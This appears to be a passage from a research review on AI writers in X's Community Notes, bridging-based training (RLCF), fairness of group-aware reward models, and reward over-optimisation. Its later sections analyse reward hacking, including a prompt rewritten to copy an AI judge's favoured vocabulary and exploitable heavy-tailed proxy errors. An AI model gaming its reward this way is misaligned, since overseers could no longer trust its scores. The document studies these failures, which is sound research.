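Li and Bakker tested one AI writer. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, an analysis by the American think tank R Street Institute, covers all 24 AI accounts active between September 2025 and March 2026. Together these accounts wrote 31,464 notes, 7.4% of the total. Of these, 18.0% reached Helpful status, compared with 8.9% of human notes. Among political notes, the rates were 15.8% for AI and 5.7% for humans.

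This seems to contradict the raw result from the single-writer trial, where human notes did better. The results probably differ because the human notes were on different posts. In Li and Bakker's sample, human notes reached Helpful status 18.0% of the time, about twice the 8.9% average that R Street Institute reports for human notes over an overlapping period. That sample contains only posts that users had flagged and that an AI writer had judged worth correcting. In general, people can write notes on any post, including ones that hardly anyone sees. They can also write notes saying that a post is not misleading, which AI writers cannot do. The choice of post could account for most of the gap between the two rates.

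R Street Institute puts more weight on what it calls the verdict success rate, which counts only notes that reached a final verdict of Helpful or Not Helpful. By that measure, AI notes scored 88.8% and human notes 68.5%. The measure is useful for separating bad notes from notes that nobody rated. It is less useful for judging cross-party approval, because it also leaves out the notes that failed to bridge, which X's algorithm held back because their support came mainly from one side. A writer that produced many one-sided notes could still have an excellent verdict success rate.

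Verdict success rates also varied widely between AI accounts. They were above 86% for each of the seven busiest accounts, but only 31.6% and 46.2% for two smaller ones, well below the human average. Any overall result for "AI notes" therefore depends on which accounts were active.

### How much of the Community Writer's success is writing

X's Community Writer has the most impressive figures. Miller and colleagues report that between 2 and 29 June 2026 it submitted 41% of all proposed notes and produced 52% of the Helpful ones, using 22% of contributors' ratings. Those shares imply that its notes reached Helpful status about 1.6 times as often as all other notes, and that it produced nearly four times as many Helpful notes per rating.

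Better writing is only one possible reason for these figures. The system also chooses promising posts, discards most of its drafts, submits early and withdraws notes that start badly, and each of these improves at least one figure.

Operators can adjust the system's success rate by changing how posts are filtered, without changing how the notes are written. X's smallest feed contains posts that many users have asked to have checked. The largest feed is about 57 times bigger but covers only three times as many of the posts that got a Helpful human note, so such posts are roughly 19 times rarer in it. Yet in both feeds, the system produced a Helpful note for 10.5% of the posts on which it submitted one. Miller and colleagues had set stricter thresholds for the larger feeds to keep the rate up.

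The Community Writer's speed also helps. On posts where it and someone else both proposed a note that stayed up, the Community Writer's came first 60% of the time. Early notes have longer to collect ratings, an advantage that Li and Bakker's writer lacked. Speed probably also helps explain why the Community Writer's notes received 55% of all views of Helpful notes.

Deletion cannot create a Helpful note, but it saves ratings, so the 22% figure would probably be higher without it. Miller and colleagues partly account for this by counting deleted notes as low-quality outcomes, alongside Not Helpful ones. They also simulated applying the same deletion model to other writers' notes. Among notes that had enough ratings for a verdict or that their writer had deleted, the Community Writer still had the highest Helpful rate, though its lead over other AI writers was only just significant ($p=0.037$).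 The other AI writers mostly worked from the smaller feeds, so even this comparison does not isolate writing quality.

Miller and colleagues also report that 42% of posts with a Helpful note had notes only from AI writers, which they take as a sign that people saw no need to propose an alternative. Some contributors may have been satisfied with the AI note, but others may never have seen the post, or may have stopped writing notes because an AI usually writes one first. The data are consistent with all three explanations. People were still the only writers on 30% of posts with a Helpful note, so human writers have not become redundant.

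Miller and colleagues do not report a comparison of CN Grok with the general-purpose Grok 4.20 on the random 10% of posts where the system may submit notes from both. That comparison would be the closest thing to a test of training on community data. They also say that their evidence on different writing techniques is limited.

Even that comparison would test something narrower than whether RLCF works. The system submits both notes only if both drafts pass its filters, so the comparison would exclude posts where one model's draft failed. Contributors might also see the two notes side by side and let one affect how they rate the other. And if CN Grok's notes did better, a bridging reward might not be the reason, since X has not disclosed how it trained the model.

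### Letting contributors revise the draft

Community feedback can also improve a note without changing the model. In February 2026 X introduced Collaborative Notes, in which Grok drafts a note and contributors rate it and suggest changes. If the system accepts a suggestion, it publishes a new version for people to rate. De and colleagues analysed all 19,146 versions published up to 5 May 2026, along with 211,850 ratings and suggestions.

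The researchers found that notes generally became more helpful as contributors sent feedback, though not with every revision. Suggestions that challenged the draft's main claim helped most, particularly when they came from active contributors. Factual corrections and added context were the most likely to be included in the next version. These findings support the idea in the RLCF proposal that free-text comments could help train a model.

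The evidence on what drives the gains is limited because only 285 revisions had both an accepted suggestion and a score before and after. The finished notes reached Helpful status less often than notes written by people alone or by AI alone. De and colleagues point to a shortage of ratings, and found that Collaborative Notes mostly appear on posts that attract no other notes. Each new version also counts as a new note and needs its own ratings. Asking volunteers for richer feedback can therefore improve a note but still leave it with too few ratings to appear.

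### Trust among readers

Raters volunteer to judge notes, so their approval does not show that ordinary readers trust the notes. Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs (2024) tested readers directly in *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, showing 36 social media posts, some misleading and some not, to 1,810 Americans. The misleading posts carried either a simple warning flag, from experts or from the community, or a community note that explained the problem.

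People on both sides of politics trusted the notes more than the flags, and the notes also made them better at recognising misleading posts. The extra trust seemed to come mainly from the explanations in the notes, and Drolsbach and colleagues found little sign that it came from greater trust in community fact-checkers.

That finding bears on the RLCF proposal's claim that trust depends on who evaluates the notes. If readers mostly respond to a clear explanation, AI notes may do well with them for that reason rather than because of who evaluated the notes, and a persuasive note might earn the same trust without community approval. The experiment cannot settle this, because it took place before X admitted AI writers and did not vary who had written the explanation. A direct test would show people identical notes and vary whether the label says a person or an AI wrote the note, and whether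 it says a divided community approved it.

Trust in the programme can also do harm before raters have reached a decision. Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes a draft note from an AI writer which claimed that an MSNBC clip of a large protest in Boston was really from 2017. The claim was wrong, and the bridging algorithm kept the note off the post because it never reached Helpful status. But screenshots of the note spread, and readers treated it as if it had been approved. Senator Ted Cruz based a post on it that he later deleted, and people accused MSNBC of manipulation.

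Readers might also feel differently if they knew how few writers there are. The news site Indicator found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. It describes the people behind such accounts as a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers. By June, the Community Writer was producing more than half of the Helpful notes. A large community still decides which notes appear, but it increasingly chooses among drafts from one company's models. If those models share a blind spot, raters may never see a note that reveals it.

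Professional fact-checkers interviewed for *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (2026) saw community-based checking as a promising way to cover more claims than they could themselves, but worried about uneven quality, bias and slow publication.

### The missing test of RLCF

None of these studies compares a model trained on a bridging reward with the same model trained in the standard way. Li and Bakker compared a prompted AI with people, and R Street Institute compared notes from the AI writers that were active with notes written by people. X's figures describe a whole production system. AI notes could outperform human notes in all of these comparisons even if RLCF had no advantage over ordinary preference training.

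A proper test would train two copies of the same base model, one on pooled preference labels and the other on a predicted bridging score, with the same posts, search tools and amount of training. A third, untrained copy with a good prompt would show whether either kind of training improved on prompting alone. Each post would go to one of the three at random, and every note would be submitted the same length of time after its post appeared. The filters and the deletion model would have to be switched off, or at least be identical for all three, because a filter trained on ratings could hide most of the difference between them.

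The main result should be each political group's ratings, since an average or an intercept can rise when only one group rates the notes higher. Outside fact-checkers would need to judge the notes' accuracy without knowing which model wrote them. A separate survey could measure trust among people who do not rate notes.

Such a test would need more notes than Li and Bakker's trial. By a standard calculation, an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the Helpful rate from 13% to 16% requires about 2,200 notes for each model, or 6,600 in all. X could probably collect enough in about a month, since the Community Writer submitted notes on nearly 9,000 posts from its largest feed in four weeks. An outside team working at the rate of Li and Bakker's writer, which averaged under 18 notes a day, would need a little over a year.

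## Controlled evidence on whether group-aware reward models are fairer

Researchers have tested parts of the idea behind RLCF in smaller experiments, mostly with general chatbots. These experiments compare models trained on the same kind of data, with and without taking into account who gave the ratings. The field data from X do not allow this comparison.

### Whose opinions existing reward models favour

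Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, measured which groups' opinions seven public reward models favour by default. The main test used OpinionQA, a set of 493 multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys, with the answers of 60 demographic groups. Yang paired each question with every possible answer in turn, recorded the reward model's scores and converted them into shares:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{r_c}}{\sum_k e^{r_k}}$$

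Here $r_c$ is the score for answer $c$. For questions with $N$ ordered answers, the alignment between these shares and a group's actual answers is $1 - W/(N-1)$. The Wasserstein distance $W$ is the smallest total movement needed to turn one set of shares into the other, where each movement is the probability moved times the number of steps it moves. For example, if the scores for four answers, from "very good" to "very bad", are 2, 1, 0 and 0, the shares are 61%, 22%, 8% and 8%. If a group's own answers split 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the alignment is 0.88.

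The choice of reward model affected alignment more than the choice of group. Yang also used PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on chatbot answers that records participants' traits, such as age, religion and region. On PRISM, alignment with the participants as a whole ranged from 0.73 for one reward model to 0.93 for another.

On OpinionQA, however, every model aligned best with much the same groups. The average correlation between two models' rankings of the groups was 0.67. It was 0.91 for income groups and 0.83 for political parties, but only 0.30 for ethnic groups. The models aligned best with people from the American South and people with less formal education. People with low incomes also ranked high, while people with more extreme political views and members of some religious groups ranked low. The rankings were less consistent on PRISM, where the correlations ranged from 0.08 to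 0.66 depending on the trait.

This pattern differs from earlier findings, summarised by Gârbacea, that language models themselves express opinions closest to those of liberal, educated and Western people. Some of the difference may come from Yang's measure, which favours groups that disagree internally. A reward model that scored four answers equally would have an alignment of 0.93 with a group that split 30%, 30%, 20% and 20%, but only 0.57 with a group that split 85%, 10%, 3% and 2%. People with extreme political views probably agree with each other more than moderates do, so their low ranking could partly reflect that agreement. The rankings also do not show how far behind the lowest groups are.

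Yang also tested for stereotypes with the BBQ benchmark. One question describes a Christian and a Muslim who both fled the scene of a bombing, and asks who planted the bomb. Without further information, the right answer is that nobody can tell. One reward model never gave that kind of answer its highest score, while another tended to prefer it. The models showed no common pattern of stereotyping, so developers would have to test the particular model they planned to use.

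A simple remedy would be to tell the reward model whose preferences to apply. Yang tried adding a short description of a person, an instruction to answer as a member of a group, and a survey question with the group's answer filled in. The effects were small (0.06 to 0.15 on a standard scale), and most models matched the target group better without the added text. Yang ran these models in 2024, and newer ones built on stronger language models may follow such instructions better.

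### Training for the worst-off group

Changing the training itself is a more direct approach. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, trained a separate reward model for each group and then trained one policy to do as well as possible for whichever group was worst off:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{u}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}\big)$$

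Here $r_u$ is the reward model for group $u$. The method requires data on which labels came from the same person, but not on which group each person belongs to. It starts with several reward models and assigns each annotator to the one that best predicts their choices. It then retrains each reward model on the choices of its assigned annotators, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. During policy training, it finds the group with the lowest expected reward at each step and updates the policy to raise that group's reward.

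Chakraborty and colleagues first trained a single reward model without this method, using the combined labels of two groups of annotators with different preferences, which they simulated with GPT-4. When the groups were the same size, the model ranked answers correctly 67% of the time for the first group and 70% for the second. When the first group outnumbered the second by ten to one, accuracy rose to 72% for the majority but fell to 42% for the minority, which is worse than guessing.

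Overall accuracy would hide this failure, because on test data with the same ten-to-one mix it would be 69%, the same as in the balanced case.

The researchers then trained policies based on Tulu 2, a 7-billion-parameter language model. In three tests, each with a different pair of simulated groups, they used GPT-4 to judge how often each policy's answers beat the original model's by each group's standards.

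| Test and group | MaxMin | One reward model, equal groups | One reward model, ten-to-one groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1, group A | 57.5% | 56.0% | 55.1% |
| Test 1, group B | 60.0% | 52.0% | 45.1% |
| Test 2, group A | 54.5% | 53.7% | 54.0% |
| Test 2, group B | 56.0% | 54.0% | 46.0% |
| Test 3, group A | 57.8% | 55.9% | 56.0% |
| Test 3, group B | 55.6% | 52.6% | 45.0% |

Group B is the minority in the last column. Compared with that column, MaxMin raised group B's win rate by 10 to 15 points. The win rate of group A, the majority, also rose slightly, so the average went up.

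But this comparison exaggerates the benefit of the method, because Chakraborty and colleagues trained the MaxMin reward models on equal numbers of users from each group. In the middle column, which is a fairer comparison, group B gained only 2 to 8 points. Each policy answered only 50 test prompts, so a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. The results all point in the same direction, but they give little idea of how large the gain is. GPT-4 simulated the annotators and also judged the answers, so real people might not notice the same improvement.

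Whether the majority loses anything depends on how far the groups' preferences conflict. In a smaller experiment with GPT-2, 80% of simulated users wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. The single-reward policy wrote positive reviews that were too long for the minority, while the MaxMin policy's reviews were both positive and short. Neither group lost anything, because a review can easily be both. If one group wanted a note on a post and the other wanted no note, no policy could satisfy both.

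MaxMin-RLHF is also more demanding to run because it needs a reward model for each group. *MPO* (2025), which proposes mixing preferences after training, describes that method's practical limitations as notable.

### Giving struggling groups more weight

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, pursued the same goal without separate reward models. They built on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference labels directly. DPO treats the change in an answer's probability as an implicit reward, so it can use the same kind of loss that would otherwise train a reward model. The group-robust version minimises the loss of the group that the policy currently fits worst:

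$$\min_{\pi}\; \max_{g}\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi;\, D_g)$$

where $D_g$ is the data from group $g$. In practice, the algorithm gives every group a weight and raises the weights of groups with high losses. Suppose two equally large groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.5 and 0.7. With a step size of 1, one round of updates shifts the weights to 45% and 55%. If the gap persisted for ten rounds, the second group would have 88% of the weight. Normally the gap should shrink before then, because the policy is learning more from that group.

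Ramesh and colleagues tested a close variant on Gemma-2B, a small Google model, using survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. For each question, they treated the answer most people in a country had chosen as that country's preferred answer. Compared with ordinary training, the group-robust method lowered the loss and raised the accuracy for the worst-served country, and narrowed the gap between countries. The paper shows these gains in charts but does not quantify them in the text.

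A shortage of data does not seem to have caused the original gap. If the paper numbers the countries in the order it lists them, the two that did worst at the start were Egypt, with 570 questions, and Japan, with 712. India and China did better with fewer than 400 each. Giving small groups more weight would therefore have helped the wrong countries, whereas weighting by loss gave more weight to those where the model performed poorly.

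Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that focusing on the worst-off group could lower average performance, and they offer an adjustable compromise between the two goals. They also say their method has no significant advantage when groups have similar amounts of data and are equally easy to learn.

The experiment is limited evidence for a fair shared answer, because the prompt tells the model which country's preferences to use, so it can give Nigerians and Japanese people different answers to the same question. The method made those tailored answers more equal in quality, but a single note on a public post has to work for everyone. The method also did nothing for people who disagreed with the most popular answer in their own country.

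### Who rates and how to combine the ratings

Choosing raters and choosing how to combine their ratings are separate decisions, though arguments for diverse feedback often treat them together. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, varied each in turn. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot answers to prompts about gender. Each person rated five answers on five-point scales for qualities such as toxicity and emotional awareness. The researchers then used DPO to fine-tune seven models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, and had GPT-4o-mini score the results.

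Researchers trained models on equal amounts of feedback from contrasting groups to test whether it matters who does the rating. Models trained on women's ratings produced less toxic answers than models trained on men's, by 0.035 on the study's scale. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'. Changing the raters can change a model's behaviour, but these effects were small.

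These results do not show that women, liberals or White people give better feedback. Conservative and Black participants had rated the original answers as more emotionally aware than liberal and White participants did, so the groups seem to have different standards. All the trained models were then scored by a single standard, that of GPT-4o-mini. Its scores matched those of human experts 85% of the time, but this agreement does not show how each group would have judged the models. A fairness test would have members of each group rate both the model trained on their own group's feedback and the model trained on the other group's.

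Combining the ratings differently had a larger effect. Ali and colleagues trained models on all participants' toxicity ratings, with five ways of handling disagreement.

| How the researchers handled disagreement | Change in toxicity compared with no training |
|---|---|
| Kept every rating | −0.242 |
| Averaged the ratings of each answer | −0.229 |
| Took the majority vote | −0.158 |
| Used the first rater's rating | −0.146 |
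| Kept only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53% more than majority voting did. The 0.084 difference between the two methods is more than twice the effect of replacing men's ratings with women's.

Some of this difference may come from the amount of data. Each answer had about three raters, so keeping every rating gives about three times as many labels as a majority vote. Raters disagreed about 85% of the time, so the unanimous dataset was probably much smaller than the others. Averaging the ratings and using only the first rater's rating both leave one label per answer, so these two methods give the cleanest comparison. Averaging still did much better, which suggests the other raters' opinions contain useful information.

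The result supports using feedback from several raters, but it does not show that group-aware training is needed. Neither of the two best methods uses information about who the raters are, and averaging is the kind of pooling that group-aware methods are meant to replace. A model could also become less toxic overall while its answers still suited one group much better than another, so lower toxicity does not establish equal treatment.

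Toxicity fell more with finer rating scales, by 0.242 with five-point ratings, 0.225 with three-point ratings and 0.198 with two-point ratings. Community Notes already uses three levels, so it avoids most of the loss from asking for a yes or no. However, the two-point version of the experiment also had less data, because the researchers dropped neutral ratings.

All these raters judged answers from one chatbot, which the researchers chose because it had no safety filter. The experiment so did not test varied candidate answers, the remedy that Zhang and colleagues at Meta used for their Community Alignment dataset. Combining varied answers with varied raters would probably help people with minority views more than changing either alone.

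### Written principles in place of ratings

Developers can also ask the public to write the rules a model should follow. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth, Lovitt and colleagues asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. They turned the results into a constitution and used it to train a model, using a language model to apply the principles to candidate answers. For comparison, they trained a second model on principles written by the AI company Anthropic.

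The model trained on public principles had lower bias scores across nine social dimensions on BBQ, a test of stereotyping. The two models performed about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people found them similarly helpful and harmless. Their answers to political survey questions also reflected similar ideologies.

The wording of the principles probably explains the lower bias scores, and the same wording should have worked equally well if Anthropic's staff had written it. Public participation could still make the rules more legitimate, but a bias score does not measure legitimacy or show whether opposing groups like the answers.

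OpenAI's collective alignment project (2025) surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world and compared their views with the company's existing Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI reported that people largely agreed with the document, and it changed some passages where they did not. This comparison can show whether people support the rules as written, but not whether a model trained to follow them serves different groups equally well.

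### From diverse raters to fair outcomes

Demographic categories are a poor guide to what people want. Ali and colleagues measured agreement about toxicity within each group using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when people agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree completely. Alpha was 0.39 among liberals, 0.33 among conservatives and 0.38 among both women and men. A reward model for "women" would therefore hide much of their disagreement. Halpern and colleagues note that even people who match on every recorded trait can disagree sharply.

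People can also be in the minority in ways that demographic labels don't capture. Gârbacea describes a user whose tastes in formality, detail and style all differ from the majority's. If 60% of people share the majority's taste on each quality, and the tastes are independent, only 22% share it on all three. A developer could make a model equally good for men and women, or for every age group, and still leave most users dissatisfied with some aspect of its answers. MaxMin-RLHF partly avoids this problem by grouping people by their choices, but the developer still has to choose the number of groups.

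Adding more categories soon leaves too little data for each. Ali and colleagues had 5,475 toxicity ratings, a fairly large number for such a study. Dividing them by two genders, four age bands, five ethnic groups and three political positions would create 120 groups, with about 46 ratings each if people were evenly spread. A reward model trained on so few ratings would mostly reflect the tastes of the few people who gave them.

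A rule that always helps the worst-off group is especially sensitive to this noise. Suppose 20 groups are equally satisfied, but the estimate for each has a standard error of 0.1. The lowest estimate will on average be about 0.19 below the true value. The training algorithm would then favour a group that was no worse off than the others, and might make everyone else's answers worse as a result. The MaxMin experiments had two groups and the group-robust experiment on survey answers had five, so neither shows how well the methods work with many small groups.

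A reward model that treats groups equally can also produce a policy that does not. In Chakraborty and colleagues' first test, the single reward model trained on equal groups was slightly more accurate for group B than for group A (70% against 67%), but the policy trained with it had a lower win rate for group B (52% against 56%). The test used only 50 prompts, so this reversal could be due to chance. If it is real, one possible reason is that the reward model's errors on the policy's new answers affect one group more than the other.

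The training method can matter as much as the ratings. Ali and colleagues trained models on toxicity and emotional awareness together, using two methods with the same amount of data. DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159, but Group Relative Policy Optimization, a reinforcement learning method that compares groups of sampled answers rather than groups of people, reduced it by only 0.020. DPO reduced toxicity more, by 0.243, when models were trained on toxicity alone. If a developer added a fairness goal to a reward that already covered several other qualities, the policy might likewise improve less on fairness than the reward model's test scores suggest.

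## Why a reward built from many raters can still be over-optimised

A larger and more varied group of raters removes only some of the errors in a reward. Training then favours answers that score too high because of the remaining errors. The amount of harm depends on how strongly the developer optimises for the reward, and researchers have measured this relationship mainly with ordinary reward models.

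### The 2022 measurement

Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI measured over-optimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Asking people to score every stage of training would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of human raters. They had this "gold" model label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels. Finally, they optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

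As optimisation continued, the proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose and later fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two simple curves describe the gold reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Both measure the gain over the starting model. The coefficient $\alpha$ reflects how fast the gold reward rises at first, and $\beta$ how quickly further optimisation erodes the gain. (This $\beta$ is a fitted number, unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty.)

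Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so the peak is at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$, where the gold reward is $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$. For reinforcement learning, the slope is $\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta$, so the peak is at $d = \exp(\alpha/\beta - 1)$, where the gold reward is $\beta d$. The gain falls to zero at twice the peak distance for best-of-n and at about 2.7 times the peak distance for reinforcement learning.

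For example, if $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the best-of-n curve peaks at $d = 2.5$ with a gain of 1.25. Reaching that peak takes about 1,400 samples per prompt, by the usual formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling. If $\beta$ is 0.4, the peak gain halves to 0.63 and takes 12 samples to reach.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve has an infinite slope at zero and probably fails for very small $d$. Larger proxy models had a smaller $\beta$. In reinforcement learning, a single $\alpha$ fitted proxies of every size, so a larger reward model helped by slowing the decline. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies barely beat chance.

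KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods, because reinforcement learning needs a much larger KL divergence to make the same progress. At equal proxy reward, the methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold reward. Adding a KL penalty did not improve the gold reward at any given KL divergence. It had an effect like stopping training early, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

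In RLCF, the gold model corresponds to the community's real ratings, so the laws describe what happens when predicted ratings drift from them. Gao and colleagues state that the laws do not capture the gap between the labels people give and what they actually want. They also warn that the laws may break down for models that can deliberately manipulate a reward model, which the models they studied could not do.

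### Later tests of the curves

Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard. The reinforcement learning curve fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence itself. But a quadratic in $d$, the same shape as the best-of-n law, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning curve. The data therefore support a rise and fall in win rate but don't show which formula is right.

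The 2022 study found no clean rule for the effect of more preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* supplies one. With $M$ comparisons and a KL limit of $K$, its theory puts the achievable gain at roughly

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)}$$

up to a constant. Here a 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled up to 300,000 comparisons, and the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For each proxy, the researchers recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n could reach with up to 8,192 samples. That peak grew in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, which explained about 95–99% of its variation. The pattern survived when they added noise that changed a third of the labels.

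The gain therefore grows slowly with more data. If it were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only 40%. The formula also implies that the safe KL limit grows with the logarithm of the amount of data, so ten times as many ratings justify only a small increase in optimisation. The exact shape is less certain, because a plain logarithm fitted nearly as well in several settings. Like the 2022 study, the experiment treated the source of the labels as correct by definition, so it did not test the effect of mistakes that all raters share.

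### A hundred drafts and many raters

A simple model shows what more raters can and cannot do about shared mistakes. Suppose each draft of a note has a true value $V$, an error $S$ that every rater makes, and an individual error $E_j$ for each of $k$ raters. The proxy is the raters' average:

$$P = V + S + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} E_j$$

All the parts are independent and normally distributed around zero. The variances are 1 for true value, 0.5 for shared error and 1 for each individual error. Averaging reduces the variance of the individual part to $1/k$ but doesn't change the other two, so the proxy's variance is $1.5 + 1/k$.

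Now a system writes $n$ drafts and submits the one with the highest proxy. The winner's score is on average $m_n$ standard deviations above the mean, and $m_n$ is 2.51 for 100 drafts. That lead divides among the parts in proportion to their variances, a result that Gao and colleagues derive for a gold reward with independent noise. The winner's expected true value is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid \text{winner}] = \frac{m_n}{\sqrt{1.5 + 1/k}}$$

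and its expected shared error is half as much.

| Raters | Winner's proxy score | True value | Shared error | Averaged individual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.96 | 1.59 | 0.79 | 1.59 |
| 10 | 3.17 | 1.98 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| No limit | 3.07 | 2.05 | 1.02 | 0.00 |

More raters help. The winner's true value rises from 1.59 with one rater to 1.98 with ten, but an unlimited number would add only another 0.07, which is still short of the 2.51 that perfect selection would give. The winner's shared error also rises, from 0.79 with one rater to 1.02 with an unlimited number, because as individual errors average out, the errors that all raters share have more influence on the selection. With one rater, shared error accounts for a third of the amount by which the proxy overstates the winner's value. That share rises to 83% with ten raters and 100% with an unlimited number.

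A bridging score can remove one kind of error that this model leaves out. If the left overrates a draft by as much as the right underrates it, the two errors cancel at the midpoint between the camps, even when one camp has many more raters.

This model cannot show over-optimisation in the strict sense, because true value never falls in it. With unlimited raters, increasing the number of drafts from 100 to 10,000 raises the winner's true value from 2.05 to 3.14 and its shared error from 1.02 to 1.57. The proxy increasingly overstates the winner's value, but each extra draft still raises true value on average. The falls in true value that researchers observed must have a cause that this model leaves out.

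### What makes true value fall

An imperfect proxy does not have to make true quality decline. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives the example of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant, which gets the numbers wrong but ranks every answer correctly. Drawing on work by Khalaf and colleagues, Wahi lists four possible paths for true quality under selection. It can improve throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

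The score can also rise while quality stays the same. In one production system that Wahi describes, a revised prompt raised the share of explanations an AI judge accepted from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying the vocabulary the judge tended to favour, but the system became no more precise at finding defects. This happened without any change to a model's weights, so an AI note writer faces the same risk if its operators keep rewriting its prompt to please raters.

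Heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls more slowly than any exponential as the error gets larger, can cause serious failures. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty gives little protection against them. If errors make the proxy reward heavy-tailed under the starting model, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from that model, but almost no gain in true value.

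Suppose the chance that the error in an answer's proxy reward exceeds $t$ is one in $t^3$. A policy could produce such answers with probability $1/t$ and otherwise behave as before. Each of those answers gains at least $t$ points from the error, so the average proxy reward rises by about a point or more, whatever the value of $t$. The KL divergence from the original policy is about 0.08 for $t = 100$ and 0.002 for $t = 10{,}000$, so exploiting the larger errors requires a smaller divergence. If the error were standard normal, the same change at $t = 100$ would require a KL divergence of about 50, because errors of that size almost never occur.

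The conclusion reverses when errors are light-tailed and independent of true value. If true value also has no ceiling, weakening the KL penalty lets true value rise without limit. Kwa and colleagues therefore tested two public reward models. The larger model's scores were roughly normal on 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model, but its scores on random strings of text were harder to classify. A search for strings that fooled it found none that raised reward much without a large KL divergence. Using the best one 1% of the time would have raised reward by only 0.026, at a KL divergence of 13.35. These results suggest light tails, though the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts.

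Heavy tails are probably a smaller danger for a bridging reward. Community Notes ratings run from 0 to 1, so the intercept that a fixed jury produces cannot take extreme values. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents this failure. The true value can still fall, however, because the size of the error can depend on it.

They give an example in which true value has a standard normal distribution. The proxy is exact for very good and very bad answers, but for those within one standard deviation of average it adds a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. The error averages zero at every level of true value, so the proxy is unbiased. If a developer accepts only answers that score above 1, their average true value is 0.74. Raising the threshold to 3 lowers that average to 0.34, because about 97% of the answers that pass are middling ones whose scores were raised by error.

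Kwa and colleagues suspect that a dependence of this kind explains why reward models with light tails still over-optimise. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to unfamiliar answers. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may learn to reward length without limit, and the policy will eventually write answers far longer than any in that data. The two explanations are compatible because errors on unfamiliar answers can be large where quality is poor.

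The RLCF proposal suggests a novelty bonus as a remedy for bland notes. But rewarding unusual notes pushes the policy towards text that raters have never judged, where the rating predictor has the least evidence.

### Why agreement between raters can mislead

In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) analysed which errors in a reward developers can detect by checking whether the raters disagree. They studied panels of AI judges, but the algebra applies to any raters who use a common scale.

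If $J$ judges have errors of equal variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\rho$, the variance of their average error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

The average of $J$ raters whose errors have correlation $\rho$ has the same error variance as the average of $J/(1 + (J-1)\rho)$ independent raters. In the model of a hundred drafts, each rater's total error has a variance of 1.5, of which 0.5 is shared, so the correlation is one third. Ten raters are then equivalent to 2.5 independent ones, and adding more raters can never raise that number above three.

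Disagreement among raters measures only the part of their error that averaging reduces. In the same model, the expected spread among ten raters' scores is 0.9 whether the variance of their shared error is 0, 0.5 or 5. Raters can therefore disagree widely and still give a sound average, or agree closely because they all made the same mistake.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that developers cannot detect a shared error from the scores alone. If every rater gives a note 0.8, the note could deserve 0.8, or it could deserve 0.5 and every rater could have overrated it by 0.3. The scores and any statistics computed from them would be the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires outside evidence of quality.

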